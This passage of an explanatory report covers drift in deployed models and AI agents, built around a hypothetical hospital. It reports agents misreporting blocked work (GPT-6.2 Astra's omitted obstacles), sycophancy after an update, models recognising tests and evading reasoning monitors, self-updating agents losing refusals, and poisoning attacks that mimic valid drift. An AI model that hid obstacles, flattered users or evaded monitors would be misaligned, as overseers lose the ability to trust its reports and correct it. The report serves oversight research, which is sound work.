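Shao and colleagues found a larger effect of memory in September 2025. They let a coding agent solve software problems for three rounds and summarize its strategies. It then refused 54.4% of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4% before it had any memories. It succeeded in producing harmful code in 20.6% of cases, up from 0.6%, and neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter.

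The researchers also gave seven leading models records of past cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In one medical case, the records showed that reassurance had earned good feedback, and the agent suggested deep breathing to a user who had been shot. In more than 60% of cases, the models chose actions that had worked before but now harmed the user or the business. The researchers wrote these 40 cases by hand, so the figure shows how strongly misleading records can affect an agent but not how often such records arise. Results were similar when they simulated the conversations that produced the records.

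Retraining gradually made some models less safe. In the Absolute-Zero method, a model invents coding problems and trains itself to solve them. Shao and colleagues tested two such models every 10 steps over 200 training steps, and their safety on a standard set of harmful requests trended downward. A self-trained agent that operates a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and began clicking on phishing sites it had previously avoided.

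New tools carry a different risk. Agents created and reused tools with potential security flaws in over 76% of cases, and they failed to reject malicious tools from outside nearly 93% of the time. These figures show how dangerous it is to let an agent extend its own toolset, but they don't measure whether the agents became less safe over time.

### SEABench and its baseline of zero

SEABench, from September 2026, was designed to show both how agents gain ability and how they lose safety. It simulates a personal assistant with access to 89 files about a fictional person's email, health, finances and travel. Each of its 48 sequences has five tasks during which the agent may update itself, followed by five safety tests. The agent can complete every safety test without doing anything unsafe. Das and colleagues ran three models, each alongside a copy that could not update itself.

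The self-updating agents completed 47.2% of the later tasks, against 35.7% for the fixed copies. They also failed 316 of 720 safety tests, or 43.9%, while the fixed copies failed none.

The zero reflects how the researchers chose the tests. They kept only candidates that the fixed agent had passed, then rewrote them up to five times to find versions that the updated agent would fail and the fixed one would pass. Of all 3,435 candidates they tried, the updated agents failed 1,105 (32%) and the fixed agents failed 833 (24%). This comparison is fairer, though it also comes from a search for failures. Both agents failed on 591 candidates, so many of the unsafe responses had nothing to do with self-updating.

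Agents that could change their tools failed more of the final safety tests (56%) than those that could change their instruction files (39%) or how they handled memory (37%). In one case, an agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only on request, when it should have removed them by default. The mistake affected every later task that used the tool.

All three studies used benchmarks or simulated settings. Together they are good evidence that self-updating can make an agent less safe while it gets better at its tasks. A hospital can't use them to estimate how often this happens in real use, where tasks are less contrived and people may correct the agent.

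### Two updates by OpenAI

Changes by the provider have affected users. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI also believes that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

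Before release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update because of the users' response. User approval was a poor basis for that decision because the change that pleased users also caused the harm.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's account doesn't include the rate of sycophantic answers before or after, so outsiders can't judge how large the change was.

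A second, less dramatic case comes from OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026). The new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests it more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked its work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, covers this behavior in a section called "Blocker Deception".

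An average over all the alignment tests could easily hide this change. At the hospital, an agent that can't open a laboratory report might summarize the rest of the file without mentioning the missing report, and a doctor would take the summary as complete. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions in Codex, its coding agent, by adding instructions. A hospital that runs the model in its own software would have to write and test similar instructions itself.

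### Forecasting a violation during a task

An overseer could use a monitor that steps in before an agent does something harmful. In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) forecast violations within a single task. They use "drift" to mean a series of steps that each look safe but together cause harm, such as reading a confidential file, summarizing it and emailing the summary to an outsider. Drift in this sense differs from a change in the agent over weeks or months.

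Their monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules turn these into five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. The monitor then treats the task as a Markov chain, in which the chance of moving to each level depends only on the current level. If P is the table of these chances, the forecast for the next h steps is

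probability of a violation within h steps = the entry of Pʰ for moving from the current level to "violated"

An agent at the mild level has a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated. At the elevated level, the chance of a violation is 7% per step. Starting from mild, the chance of a violation within two steps is therefore 13% + 0.74 × 13% + 0.13 × 7%, or about 24%. Within five steps it is 46%.

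Dhodapkar and Pishori ran Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and collected 357 runs. On 72 runs held back for testing, the monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and wrongly flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% and wrongly flagged 38.2%.

The results look less impressive next to the violation rates for each type of task.

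| Type of task | Runs | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 |

A rule that flagged every run in the first two rows and none in the others would catch 180 of the 186 violations, or 97%, and wrongly flag 20 of the 171 safe runs, or 12%. In a test set with the same mix, it would catch about 36 of 38 violations and wrongly flag about 4 of 34 safe runs, which matches the monitor's reported results. The monitor has a separate Markov chain for each type of task, so it may have learned little more than which types are risky. The experiment doesn't show that the monitor can tell a safe data-handling run from an unsafe one.

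The definition of a violation is also crude, because it includes accessing sensitive data and then sending an email, even if the agent removed every sensitive detail first. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this may inflate the violation rate. The hospital's agent handles medical records and sends emails all day, so this monitor would flag much of its legitimate work. The chances in P also come from an agent that wasn't changing, so the hospital would have to estimate them again after each major update.

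### Tracing harm to a single memory

If an agent starts to misbehave because of its memory, the overseer needs to know which memories to remove. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, identify these memories by replaying tasks. They return to the moment just before an action, rewrite one retrieved memory to remove any suspicious instruction, and let the agent continue. They then record whether the agent's next action changed, whether an attack that had succeeded now failed, whether a policy violation disappeared, and whether a failed task now succeeded.

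Testing four memories three times each takes 12 altered replays per action, which is too slow during real use. Pan and colleagues therefore train a smaller model on the results. It predicts the four outcomes for each memory before the agent acts, and the system rewrites any memory whose highest predicted risk exceeds a threshold.

With GPT-5.6 Luna as the agent and a 10% false-alarm rate, the detector found 55% to 73% of the harmful memories, depending on the benchmark. The best general-purpose language model tested found 40% to 56%. On the hardest benchmark, only about 4% of memories were harmful. Out of 1,000 such memories, the detector would flag about 23 of the 41 harmful ones and 96 harmless ones, so four out of five flagged memories would be harmless. That may be acceptable if rewriting a harmless memory does little damage, but it is a poor basis for deleting memories automatically.

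The benchmarks consist of memories planted by an attacker. Harm from memories that accumulate in ordinary use may be harder to trace. Zhao and colleagues found that memories can cause harm together even when each is harmless alone. For example, three of the hospital agent's notes might recommend sending complete files, in different words, and any two might be enough to make the agent do so. Rewriting one note would then change nothing, so the replays would not identify any of the three as a cause. The hospital could look for such cases by replaying tasks with groups of memories removed.

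### Persona drift and failing tasks

During a long session, a coding agent may forget instructions or repeat mistakes that the user has already pointed out. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, calls this persona drift and offers a detector that needs no access to the model's internals. It compares each user prompt with two sets of short sentences, called anchors, which describe good working habits and known mistakes:

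drift score = similarity to the good anchors − similarity to the bad anchors

When the score is low, the software adds a warning to the agent's instructions. The detector had an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance, on prompts taken from real coding sessions and labeled by a separate language model.

But the score depends on the user's prompt, not on what the agent does. Two agents that receive the same prompt get the same score, even if one follows its instructions and the other has forgotten them. The detector can recognize requests that resemble those that led to trouble before, but it can't show that an agent has changed. Wang also tested whether the warnings improve behavior in six models. The warnings significantly reduced fabrication but had no significant overall effect on the other three kinds of behavior.

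Persona vectors, an earlier method that Wang discusses, come closer to measuring the agent itself. They track a model's internal activity along directions associated with traits such as sycophancy. The method requires access to the model's weights or internal states, which customers of closed models don't have.

Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026), in *E-valuator*, start from a verifier, a model that scores each step of an agent's work. They compare how likely the scores so far would be in a run that ends in failure and in one that ends in success:

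M = probability of these scores in failed runs / probability of these scores in successful runs

In practice, they train a classifier to estimate the chance of success from the scores, then convert that estimate into this ratio. If 80% of the hospital agent's tasks succeed and the classifier now gives the current task a 15% chance of success, M is (0.85 / 0.15) × (0.8 / 0.2), or about 23. If the probabilities were exact, an alarm at M = 20 would wrongly stop at most 5% of successful tasks, however often the monitor checked. This follows from the same inequality that limits the betting tests described earlier.

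Because the probabilities are only estimates, Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from past successful runs instead. They record the highest M in each run and choose a threshold that few of those values exceed. Limiting false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 successful runs. Across six datasets and three agents, the method controlled false alarms better than the alternatives and caught more failures.

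This guarantee covers each task separately, so with 900 successful tasks a month, the hospital could still have up to 45 false alarms. The test also detects failure rather than harm. If the agent completes an employer's request by sending the full medical record, the task counts as a success. The hospital could relabel its past runs as safe or unsafe and apply the same mathematics, but this would help only if the verifier's scores differed between safe and unsafe runs.

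Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads the agent's written reasoning and looks for risks that the agent has noticed or created but not resolved. On Kimi K2.5, one of their three models, it caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of the harm from changed instructions or memory handling but only 55% from changed tools, because an agent's reasoning can look harmless while the tool it calls is unsafe. They couldn't apply the method to Grok 4.3 because its full reasoning is encrypted.

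### When the judge changes

Most hospitals cannot have people check every output of an agent, so they may use another language model as a judge, as most of the studies above did. If the judge changes, a stable agent can seem to drift.

Suppose the hospital's agent makes a harmful mistake on 10% of a difficult set of tasks. The judge catches 90% of these mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of the good outputs, so it reports a mistake rate of 9% + 4.5% = 13.5%. Then the provider updates the judge, which now wrongly flags 12% of the good outputs. The reported rate rises to 9% + 10.8% = 19.8%. This 6.3-point increase exceeds a 5-point tolerance, although the agent hasn't changed. A judge that became more lenient could hide a real decline.

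The hospital can check for this by keeping a few hundred old outputs and having the judge regrade them from time to time. The outputs haven't changed, so a consistent shift in their grades must come from the judge or its instructions. Using a fixed version of the judge also helps, as long as the provider keeps offering it.

Even a fixed judge can become less accurate when the agent changes, for example if the judge grades short answers well and the agent starts to write long ones. Testing the judge on old outputs won't detect this, so people have to grade a random sample of new ones. The hospital can combine their grades with the judge's in the same way that prediction-powered monitoring combines true answers with model-made ones. E-valuator has a similar weakness because its guarantee holds only for runs like those used to set the threshold. The hospital should therefore set the threshold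 again after any change to the agent or the verifier.

### When the model recognizes a test

A test is useful only if the model behaves in it as it would in use. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026 and found that the model often showed awareness of being tested. According to the news site Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI's system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), reports even more signs of such awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra. In some tests, the newer model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

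Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.5% of the tasks it recognizes as tests and 5% of all others. If it recognizes 20% of the tests, the measured rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 0.5% = 4.1%. If a new version recognizes 60%, the measured rate falls to 2.3%, although the model behaves no better in use. OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as its predecessor on most alignment tests is therefore weaker evidence than it would be for a model that couldn't recognize tests. The increase in unreported obstacles is harder to dismiss, since recognizing a test would more likely reduce such behavior than increase it.

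Tests based on real work are harder for an agent to recognize as tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misbehavior based on a simulation of the company's internal Codex traffic. The hospital could replay old requests with the names changed, or have people review a random sample of the agent's work. Reviewing real work almost entirely avoids the risk that the agent recognizes a test, but it finds harm only after it has happened.

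### Restoring an earlier agent

As Lin and colleagues point out, an overseer can reverse changes to an agent's text, such as its memories and instructions, but can't precisely roll back changes to its model's weights. The hospital can delete the note about full records and keep everything else the agent has learned. If the agent had learned the same habit by retraining its model, the hospital could load a saved copy of the old weights, but it would also lose all the later improvements.

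To make this possible, the hospital has to save the agent's memory, instructions, tools and workflow together with the model version it used. Restoring the memory alone may not be enough. If the agent has written a tool that attaches the full record by default, the tool will keep doing so after the note is gone.

The overseer can also compare the agent with a saved copy of the original by giving both the same sample of requests in a test environment where nothing leaves the hospital, then measuring task success, disclosures and wrongful refusals. If the two versions have the same weights and differ only in their stored notes, the notes are the likely cause of any consistent difference. If harm appeared suddenly, the overseer can find the update responsible by testing saved versions in between, halving the range each time. With 64 saved versions, this takes six rounds. The search won't work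 if the harm has built up a little with every memory.

If the hospital restored an old version, it would lose some of the gain from 800 to 900 completed requests. Similarly, the fixed agents in SEABench completed 11.5 percentage points fewer tasks than the updated ones. The hospital might do better to remove only the notes about sending files, or to have the agent retrieve fewer notes at a time, and then repeat the comparison. It could also add examples of refusals, provided it checks that the agent still fulfills legitimate requests.

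When the provider's update is at fault, the hospital can return to the previous model only if the provider still offers it. The agent's memory may also contain notes written under the faulty version, which remain after the switch. OpenAI saw cases where stored memories worsened GPT-4o's sycophancy, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. The hospital should review the notes written since the update or restore the memory from before it. Neither step will retrieve the medical records the agent has already sent to 12 employers.

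## When retraining repairs a model and when it makes it worse

Restoring an earlier version discards whatever a model has learned since, while retraining fits the model to newer data. Retraining repairs the model only if the newer data represent future cases better than the older data did, and even then it can cost more than it saves.

### Comparing two costs

Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, gives the basic rule that a model should be retrained when the expected cost of leaving it stale exceeds the cost of intervening. Many organizations instead retrain on fixed dates. *Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) points out that these dates can come too early, which wastes computing and validation work, or too late, after errors have accumulated.

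Suppose that retraining the hospital's sepsis model costs 40 units, where one unit is the cost of one wrong output, and that the new model will stay current for 10 days. If it prevents 6 errors a day, it saves 60 units and retraining pays. If new diagnoses are so scarce that the new model prevents only 2 errors a day, it saves 20 units and the hospital loses 20 on the deal. The hospital should retrain if

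daily saving × days the new model stays current > cost of retraining

so the break-even point here is 4 errors a day. The hospital can look up the cost of retraining, but the daily saving depends on a model that doesn't exist yet.

### CARA and the cost of staleness

*Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Mahadevan and Mathioudakis, 2023) proposes an algorithm, CARA, that estimates the loss from using the old model on the cases it now has to handle. The paper gives the example of a real estate firm whose clients ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio apartments change, the firm's model becomes less accurate for the market as a whole, but retraining it would hardly improve the answers clients receive.

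For a new case q, whose correct answer nobody knows yet, CARA computes

staleness cost = average of similarity(q, x) × loss on x, over recent labeled cases x

Similarity is 1 for identical cases and near 0 for very different ones, so a mistake on a studio apartment adds almost nothing to the staleness cost of a mansion. CARA adds up this cost over all new cases, then subtracts the same sum for the model's training data. The subtraction removes errors that retraining can't fix. If the hospital merely receives more borderline patients, whom the model has always tended to get wrong, both sums rise and the difference stays small.

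The overseer has to express the cost of retraining in the same unit as the staleness cost. In one example, training takes 5 seconds, which the overseer counts as equivalent to 150 wrong answers. One variant of CARA retrains when the latest staleness cost passes a threshold, another when the running total does, and a third at fixed intervals. Each uses the threshold or interval that would have minimized total cost on past data.

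The table shows the accuracy and average number of retrains for the first variant and two drift detectors on real data, averaged over a range of retraining costs.

| Data | Never retrain | CARA | ADWIN | DDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | 64% | 68%, 2.4 retrains | 72%, 20.0 retrains | 73%, 11.6 retrains |
| Flight delays | 54% | 60%, 27.7 retrains | 62%, 24.0 retrains | 60%, 10.6 retrains |
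| Forest cover | 53% | 66%, 16.6 retrains | 80%, 43.2 retrains | 76%, 26.0 retrains |

These averages don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that CARA is more accurate than the detectors and retrains less often. CARA was never more accurate than either detector, and on the flight data it retrained more often than both. Its advantage is in total cost, which on the electricity data was 8% above the best possible, compared with 286% for ADWIN. This matters when retraining is expensive, but Mahadevan and Mathioudakis measure total cost with CARA's own staleness formula, which favors CARA.

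### Forecasting models that don't exist yet

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, object that CARA assumes nearly stationary data and a task whose difficulty stays constant. Their method, UPF, forecasts the error rates of current and future models and looks for the plan with the lowest

total cost = α × number of retrains + sum of the error rates in each period

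Here α is the cost of one retrain divided by the cost of getting every case in a period wrong. With 100 patients a day, the hospital's α is 40/100, or 0.4.

UPF fits a linear regression to the results of a handful of past models on later data. The regression predicts a model's error rate from when it was trained, when it is in use, the time between the two, and the measured shift in the data. Because so few examples make the forecast uncertain, UPF predicts a range of total costs with and without a retrain. It retrains if the 95th percentile is lower with the retrain.

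A simpler result can rule out retraining without a forecast. If the error rates of models from successive days never differ by more than L on the same data, the cheapest plan for T days contains at most T − √(α/L) retrains. With L at 0.4 percentage points, the hospital's limit for 10 days is 10 − √(0.4/0.004) = 0 retrains, so it should keep the old model.

UPF had the lowest cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA had the lowest on the seventh, the flight data. On electricity prices, with α at 0.9, UPF almost never retrained, and its cost was within 1% of the cost of a schedule computed with perfect foresight. With α at 0.1, UPF retrained 2.5 times on average and reached 75% accuracy, while the perfect-foresight schedule retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%. ADWIN retrained equally often in both cases because it doesn't factor in cost. UPF's weakness is that it extrapolates from past models,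 which contain no example of what happens to the error rate when a new strain appears.

### Learning the timing from errors

PILOT learns when to retrain from a model's recent errors. Kwak, Jung and Park (2027), in *Pseudo-Label-Triggered Retraining from Forecast Errors for Online Time Series Forecasting*, a paper released in September 2026 ahead of a conference the following February, designed it for models that forecast quantities such as traffic or electricity use, where the true value always arrives. On past data, PILOT computes at each moment

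worsening = average error over the next 48 hours − average error over the last 48 hours

and trains a small neural network to predict this number from the most recent errors. During use, the next 48 hours are unknown, so PILOT relies on the network's prediction. It retrains the forecasting model when the prediction is more than one standard deviation above its running average, with at least 100 hours between retrains.

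Kwak and colleagues compared PILOT with six other policies on eight standard datasets, using three forecasting models. PILOT had the best average rank with all three models. Its lead over every other policy was statistically significant with two of the models, but with the third, four of the six differences could have been due to chance. CARA and UPF did not consistently beat a plain schedule.

To check whether timing mattered, Kwak and colleagues also spread the same number of retrains evenly over the test period. This did worse than never retraining on four of the eight datasets. On one of these, an hourly series from an electricity transformer, 17 evenly spaced retrains raised the error from 0.457 to 0.562. But in the main experiment, an ordinary schedule with 16 retrains lowered the error on the same data to 0.451. Schedules this similar should not have opposite effects, so something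 other than timing probably caused the higher error.

PILOT also predicts only that errors will rise, not that retraining would reduce them. If the lactate feed breaks, errors rise and PILOT may retrain on broken data.

### Schedules against triggers

Retraining on a fixed schedule can work better than retraining when a detector signals drift. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared policies in 3,933 runs, with a limited number of retrains and a delay before each new model took over. For models that stayed fixed between retrains, a schedule beat both an error threshold and the drift detector ADWIN under sudden and gradual drift, by about 9 to 16 percentage points of accuracy on simulated data. The error threshold used most of its retrains in response to noise before the drift began, and ADWIN missed gradual drift. These two methods did better than the schedule only when old conditions kept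 returning, and in that case an overseer could also reuse a stored model.

When the model also learned from every new case, no retraining policy did meaningfully better than never retraining. All these runs used a simple linear model that received correct answers immediately. The results may also depend on the limit of 5 to 20 retrains, since every false alarm used up one of them. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports the opposite result when answers were delayed, with a cautious learned policy outperforming a schedule that updated at the same rate.

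More frequent retraining isn't always better either. In a six-year hospital simulation, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* found an average AUC of 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with half-yearly retraining and 0.892 with quarterly retraining. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined models that return a set of possible answers. On one failing task, quarterly retraining raised the share of sets containing the correct answer by 19 percentage points, though the gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. On another, the share rose from 0% to only 2%.

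### When the inputs hide the change

Dasari rejected one fraud dataset for the study because 190 of its 428 inputs had shifted without a consistent loss of performance. A trigger based on input shifts would have caused unnecessary retraining, and such a trigger can also miss a change that matters.

Shikhman (2026), in *Entropy-Triggered Retraining as Nonequilibrium Entropy Production in Deployed Machine Learning Systems*, tested one in January 2026. It estimates the relative entropy between current and reference inputs:

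D = average of [ln p(x) − ln q(x)] over recent cases x

Here p(x) is how common inputs like x are now, and q(x) is how common they were in the reference data. If nothing has changed, D is about zero. The policy retrains when D rises more than two standard deviations above its moving average, then updates the reference. Shikhman compared this policy with retraining at every step, which the paper calls daily retraining.

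| Data | Loss, daily retraining | Loss, entropy trigger | Retrains compared with daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drift | 0.559 | 0.561 | 15% |
| US stock index | 0.698 | 0.702 | 2.0% |
| Wikipedia page views | 0.646 | 0.638 | 2.7% |
| Heartbeats (ECG) | 0.129 | 0.322 | 1.5% |

In the first three rows, the trigger nearly matched daily retraining or did slightly better, with far fewer retrains. But in the stock row, neither policy beat a model that always answers 50%, which has a loss of 0.693. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct answer. The comparison also leaves out the loss without any retraining, so it doesn't show how much the other two models needed it.

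On the ECG data, where the model had to tell normal heartbeats from abnormal ones, the trigger's loss was 2.5 times as high. Shikhman attributes this to important changes in what normal and abnormal beats look like, while the overall mix of beats changed much less. Suppose 20% of all beats are unusually wide. At first, four in five wide beats are abnormal. Later, the recordings come from patients whose normal beats are wide, and only one in five is abnormal. If wide beats still make up 20% of the total, D stays at zero even though the correct answer for most wide beats has changed from abnormal to normal. Noise in the recordings and differences between patients also move D up and down, which can hide a small signal.

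This fits the limit on input-only monitoring described earlier, but the experiment doesn't prove that the limit was the cause, because daily retraining also had about 65 times as many chances to adapt. A comparison with the same number of retrains at random times would have helped separate the two explanations.

### Labels that are too few or wrong

Retraining can not only waste 40 units but also leave the hospital with a worse model. A short window of recent patients contains few sepsis cases, and a model trained only on those patients could easily learn a pattern that appeared among the sepsis cases by chance.

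Wrong labels are harder to notice, because the hospital normally tests a new model on labels from the same source. Suppose 11 of every 100 patients have sepsis, and a new coding rule leaves 3 of those cases unrecorded, all in elderly patients. A model that correctly flags all 11 would then appear to make three mistakes, while a retrained model that has learned not to flag sepsis in the elderly would appear to make none.

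### Data supplied by an attacker

An attacker can cause drift without changing the training data. *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018) describes attackers who send test cases to a fraud or spam filter, note which ones pass as legitimate, and then send many variations of those. This drift depends on the model in use, since a different filter would have let different cases through. Retraining on correctly labeled attacks can repair the damage. But if the attacker learns to imitate legitimate cases perfectly, no model can separate the two using the existing inputs, and the defender has to collect new kinds of input.

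In a poisoning attack, the attacker plants false training data so that retraining harms the model. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) distinguishes single corrupted records from groups of false records that together look like a new condition. Single records mainly slow down or distort the response to real drift, while a coherent group can set off a false alarm and lead the system to adapt to a condition that doesn't exist.

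One method for separating adversarial drift from valid drift assumes that valid drift becomes more common as data arrive, while attacks come in bursts and make up few of the cases. Its detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network that learns to reconstruct the records it usually receives. When the underlying data change, its reconstruction errors change too, and the detector signals drift if the earlier trend in these errors no longer helps to predict the next one. The detector doesn't label drift as an attack, but two safeguards limit the influence of records that look planted. One reduces the weight of extreme cases when the network updates itself, and the other switches off inputs that fit a model of noise better than they fit the clean data.

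Korycki and Krawczyk tested the new detector on 12 data streams against five others. In some tests, they gave 5% to 25% of the records a random wrong label. In others, they inserted 10 to 100 false conditions of 250 records each. They scored how well a classifier held up when each detector decided when it should adapt. With wrong labels, the new detector scored between 0.69 and 0.95, and the best-ranked rival between 0.49 and 0.87. With false conditions, the ranges were 0.60 to 0.90 and 0.26 to 0.74, respectively.

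The size of this advantage is hard to interpret. The paper defines the score as the share of performance lost, which would make the highest scores the worst, and the printed formula can't give an average above 0.2. The scores are probably meant to show the share of performance retained. The random wrong labels are also closer to ordinary noise than to an attack, although Korycki and Krawczyk insist on distinguishing the two. None of the planted data came from an attacker who knew how the detector worked.

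Such an attacker could defeat the main assumption by adding false records slowly and steadily, so that they look like valid drift. The assumption can also fail when the drift is real. The new strain at the hospital affects only children, who are 5% of patients, and its cases may arrive in clusters. A detector that discounts small, irregular groups of unusual cases could suppress the change the hospital most needs to notice.

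### Data shaped by the model's own decisions

A model can also distort its own training data without any attacker. When treatment prevents sepsis, the correct alert that prompted it looks like a false alarm, and retraining builds that error into the next model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model affected this way as a victim of its own success.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 patients with a pattern of symptoms would develop sepsis without early treatment. A hospital's model alerts doctors to patients with this pattern, and early treatment prevents half of the cases, so the records show only 30. A model retrained on these records gives such patients a 30% risk. If the hospital's alert threshold is 40%, the alerts and early treatment stop, and the sepsis rate returns to 60%. The next retraining restores the alerts, and the cycle can start over. Each new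 model fits its training data well. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* warns that updates of this kind may remove useful signals.

Scotland's SPARRA model predicts emergency hospital admissions. When researchers developed version 4, family doctors could already see the scores from version 3 and may have acted on them. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes the resulting feedback as a practical difficulty.

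Feedback can also make a harmful model look good. If a model predicts that a group of patients will die whatever doctors do, and doctors therefore withhold treatment, the deaths make the prediction look correct. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can stay accurate after deployment while its use harms patients, and that a drop in its ability to separate high-risk from low-risk patients may be a sign of benefit. Retraining would reinforce the harmful model's predictions, and it would alter a helpful model to fix a drop that resulted from the model's benefit to patients.

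Researchers call predictions that change what they predict performative. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a video platform that shows a video more prominently if it expects people to watch it for longer. In the simplest version,

actual watch time = s + β × predicted watch time

where s reflects the quality of the video and β is the strength of the feedback. Each retraining turns the latest watch time into the next prediction. With s at 2 minutes and β at 0.5, the predictions go from 2 to 3 to 3.5 and settle at 4. With β at 1.2, they go from 2 to 4.4 to 7.3 and keep growing.

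Regularized retraining adds a penalty on large predictions, with a strength δ that the platform chooses. The update becomes

new prediction = (s + β × old prediction) / (1 + δ)

and it settles whenever β, ignoring its sign, is smaller than 1 + δ. With β at 1.2 and δ at 1, the prediction settles at 2.5 minutes. The actual watch time is then 5 minutes, so the prediction is badly off, but the platform can still rank videos correctly by quality if β is the same for all of them. If it isn't, the ranking can fail. With the same penalty, a good video with s = 2 and β = 0.2 settles at 1.1 minutes, and a worse one with s = 1 and β = 1.5 settles at 2.

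Hardt also shows how to recover β by comparing three successive models. In the penalty example, the prediction rises by 0.2 minutes and then by 0.12, and (1 + δ) × 0.12/0.2 gives the correct β of 1.2. This works only if quality and feedback stay constant throughout, which an overseer who is retraining because of drift has reason to doubt.

Even when retraining settles on a model, that model may not be the best one, as Kabra and Patel (2024) show in *The Limitations of Model Retraining in the Face of Performativity*. Retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous model produced, without accounting for how the new model will change the data. In their simplest example, a prediction shifts both the average outcome and its spread. If both respond with a strength of 0.5, ordinary retraining ends with twice the lowest achievable risk. They also prove that a model retrained on a fixed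 number of cases per round never quite settles, because each round adds new sampling noise.

Regularization can solve both problems in theory. For the first, Kabra and Patel penalize large parameter values, but the right penalty depends on four quantities that describe how people respond to the model, and an overseer rarely knows them. For the second, they penalize distance from the previous model and increase the penalty every round. This suppresses the noise but makes the model adapt more and more slowly, so it is a poor choice if the world is changing for other reasons. For the sepsis model, better data would help more than a penalty. Where withholding alerts is ethical, that data could include outcomes from the randomly chosen patients without alerts mentioned earlier.

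### Checks before retraining

The hospital should know why the errors rose before it retrains the model, and none of the triggers above identifies a cause. The feed checks and the replayed faults from Leest and colleagues, both described earlier, can show whether the hospital should repair the data feed instead.

The new data also have to be trustworthy. Staff can trace records to their source and have a doctor confirm the diagnoses in a random sample. A sudden group of similar records from one source is worth checking, but staff shouldn't delete it just because it is unusual. They need to record which patients received an alert and what treatment followed. Otherwise, nobody can tell a prevented case of sepsis from a false alarm.

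Next, the hospital needs enough labels to train the candidate and to test it on patients it hasn't trained on. Suppose the old and new models disagree on 14 of every 100 patients, and the new one is right on 10 of those. It then makes 6 fewer errors a day, as in the first example. If this pattern holds, about 100 patients are enough for 95% confidence that the new model is better. But for 95% confidence that it prevents more than the break-even 4 errors a day, the hospital needs about 920 patients. Reaching that number takes more than nine of the 10 days the new model stays current. When conditions change this fast, the hospital has to act on weaker evidence that the new model prevents enough errors, which makes the remaining checks more important.

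The candidate should beat the old model on current patients, not just on stored records. In a silent trial, it runs on live data while doctors see only the old model's output. *DEPLOYR* describes such trials for 12 models that predict laboratory results. Their AUCs were generally several percentage points lower than in tests on past records, possibly in part because some stored data were not available when the models ran. The old model's alerts can still bias the comparison. If an alert leads to treatment that prevents sepsis, a candidate that would not have issued an alert appears to have been correct. Doctors can review the patients on whom the two models disagree, 14 a day in this example.

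Finally, the candidate must still perform well on protected reference cases, which are verified cases that the hospital never uses for training. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) calls for checking, at each boundary between tasks or data distributions, that earlier performance has not fallen by more than a preset tolerance. This check matters most for conditions that are rare in the newest data, because retraining can make the model worse at recognizing them. Mixing old cases into the training data helps. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) did this with a 60/40 replay scheme, and the F1 score rose from 0.52 to about 0.65 on new data and from 0.64 to 0.69 on old data.

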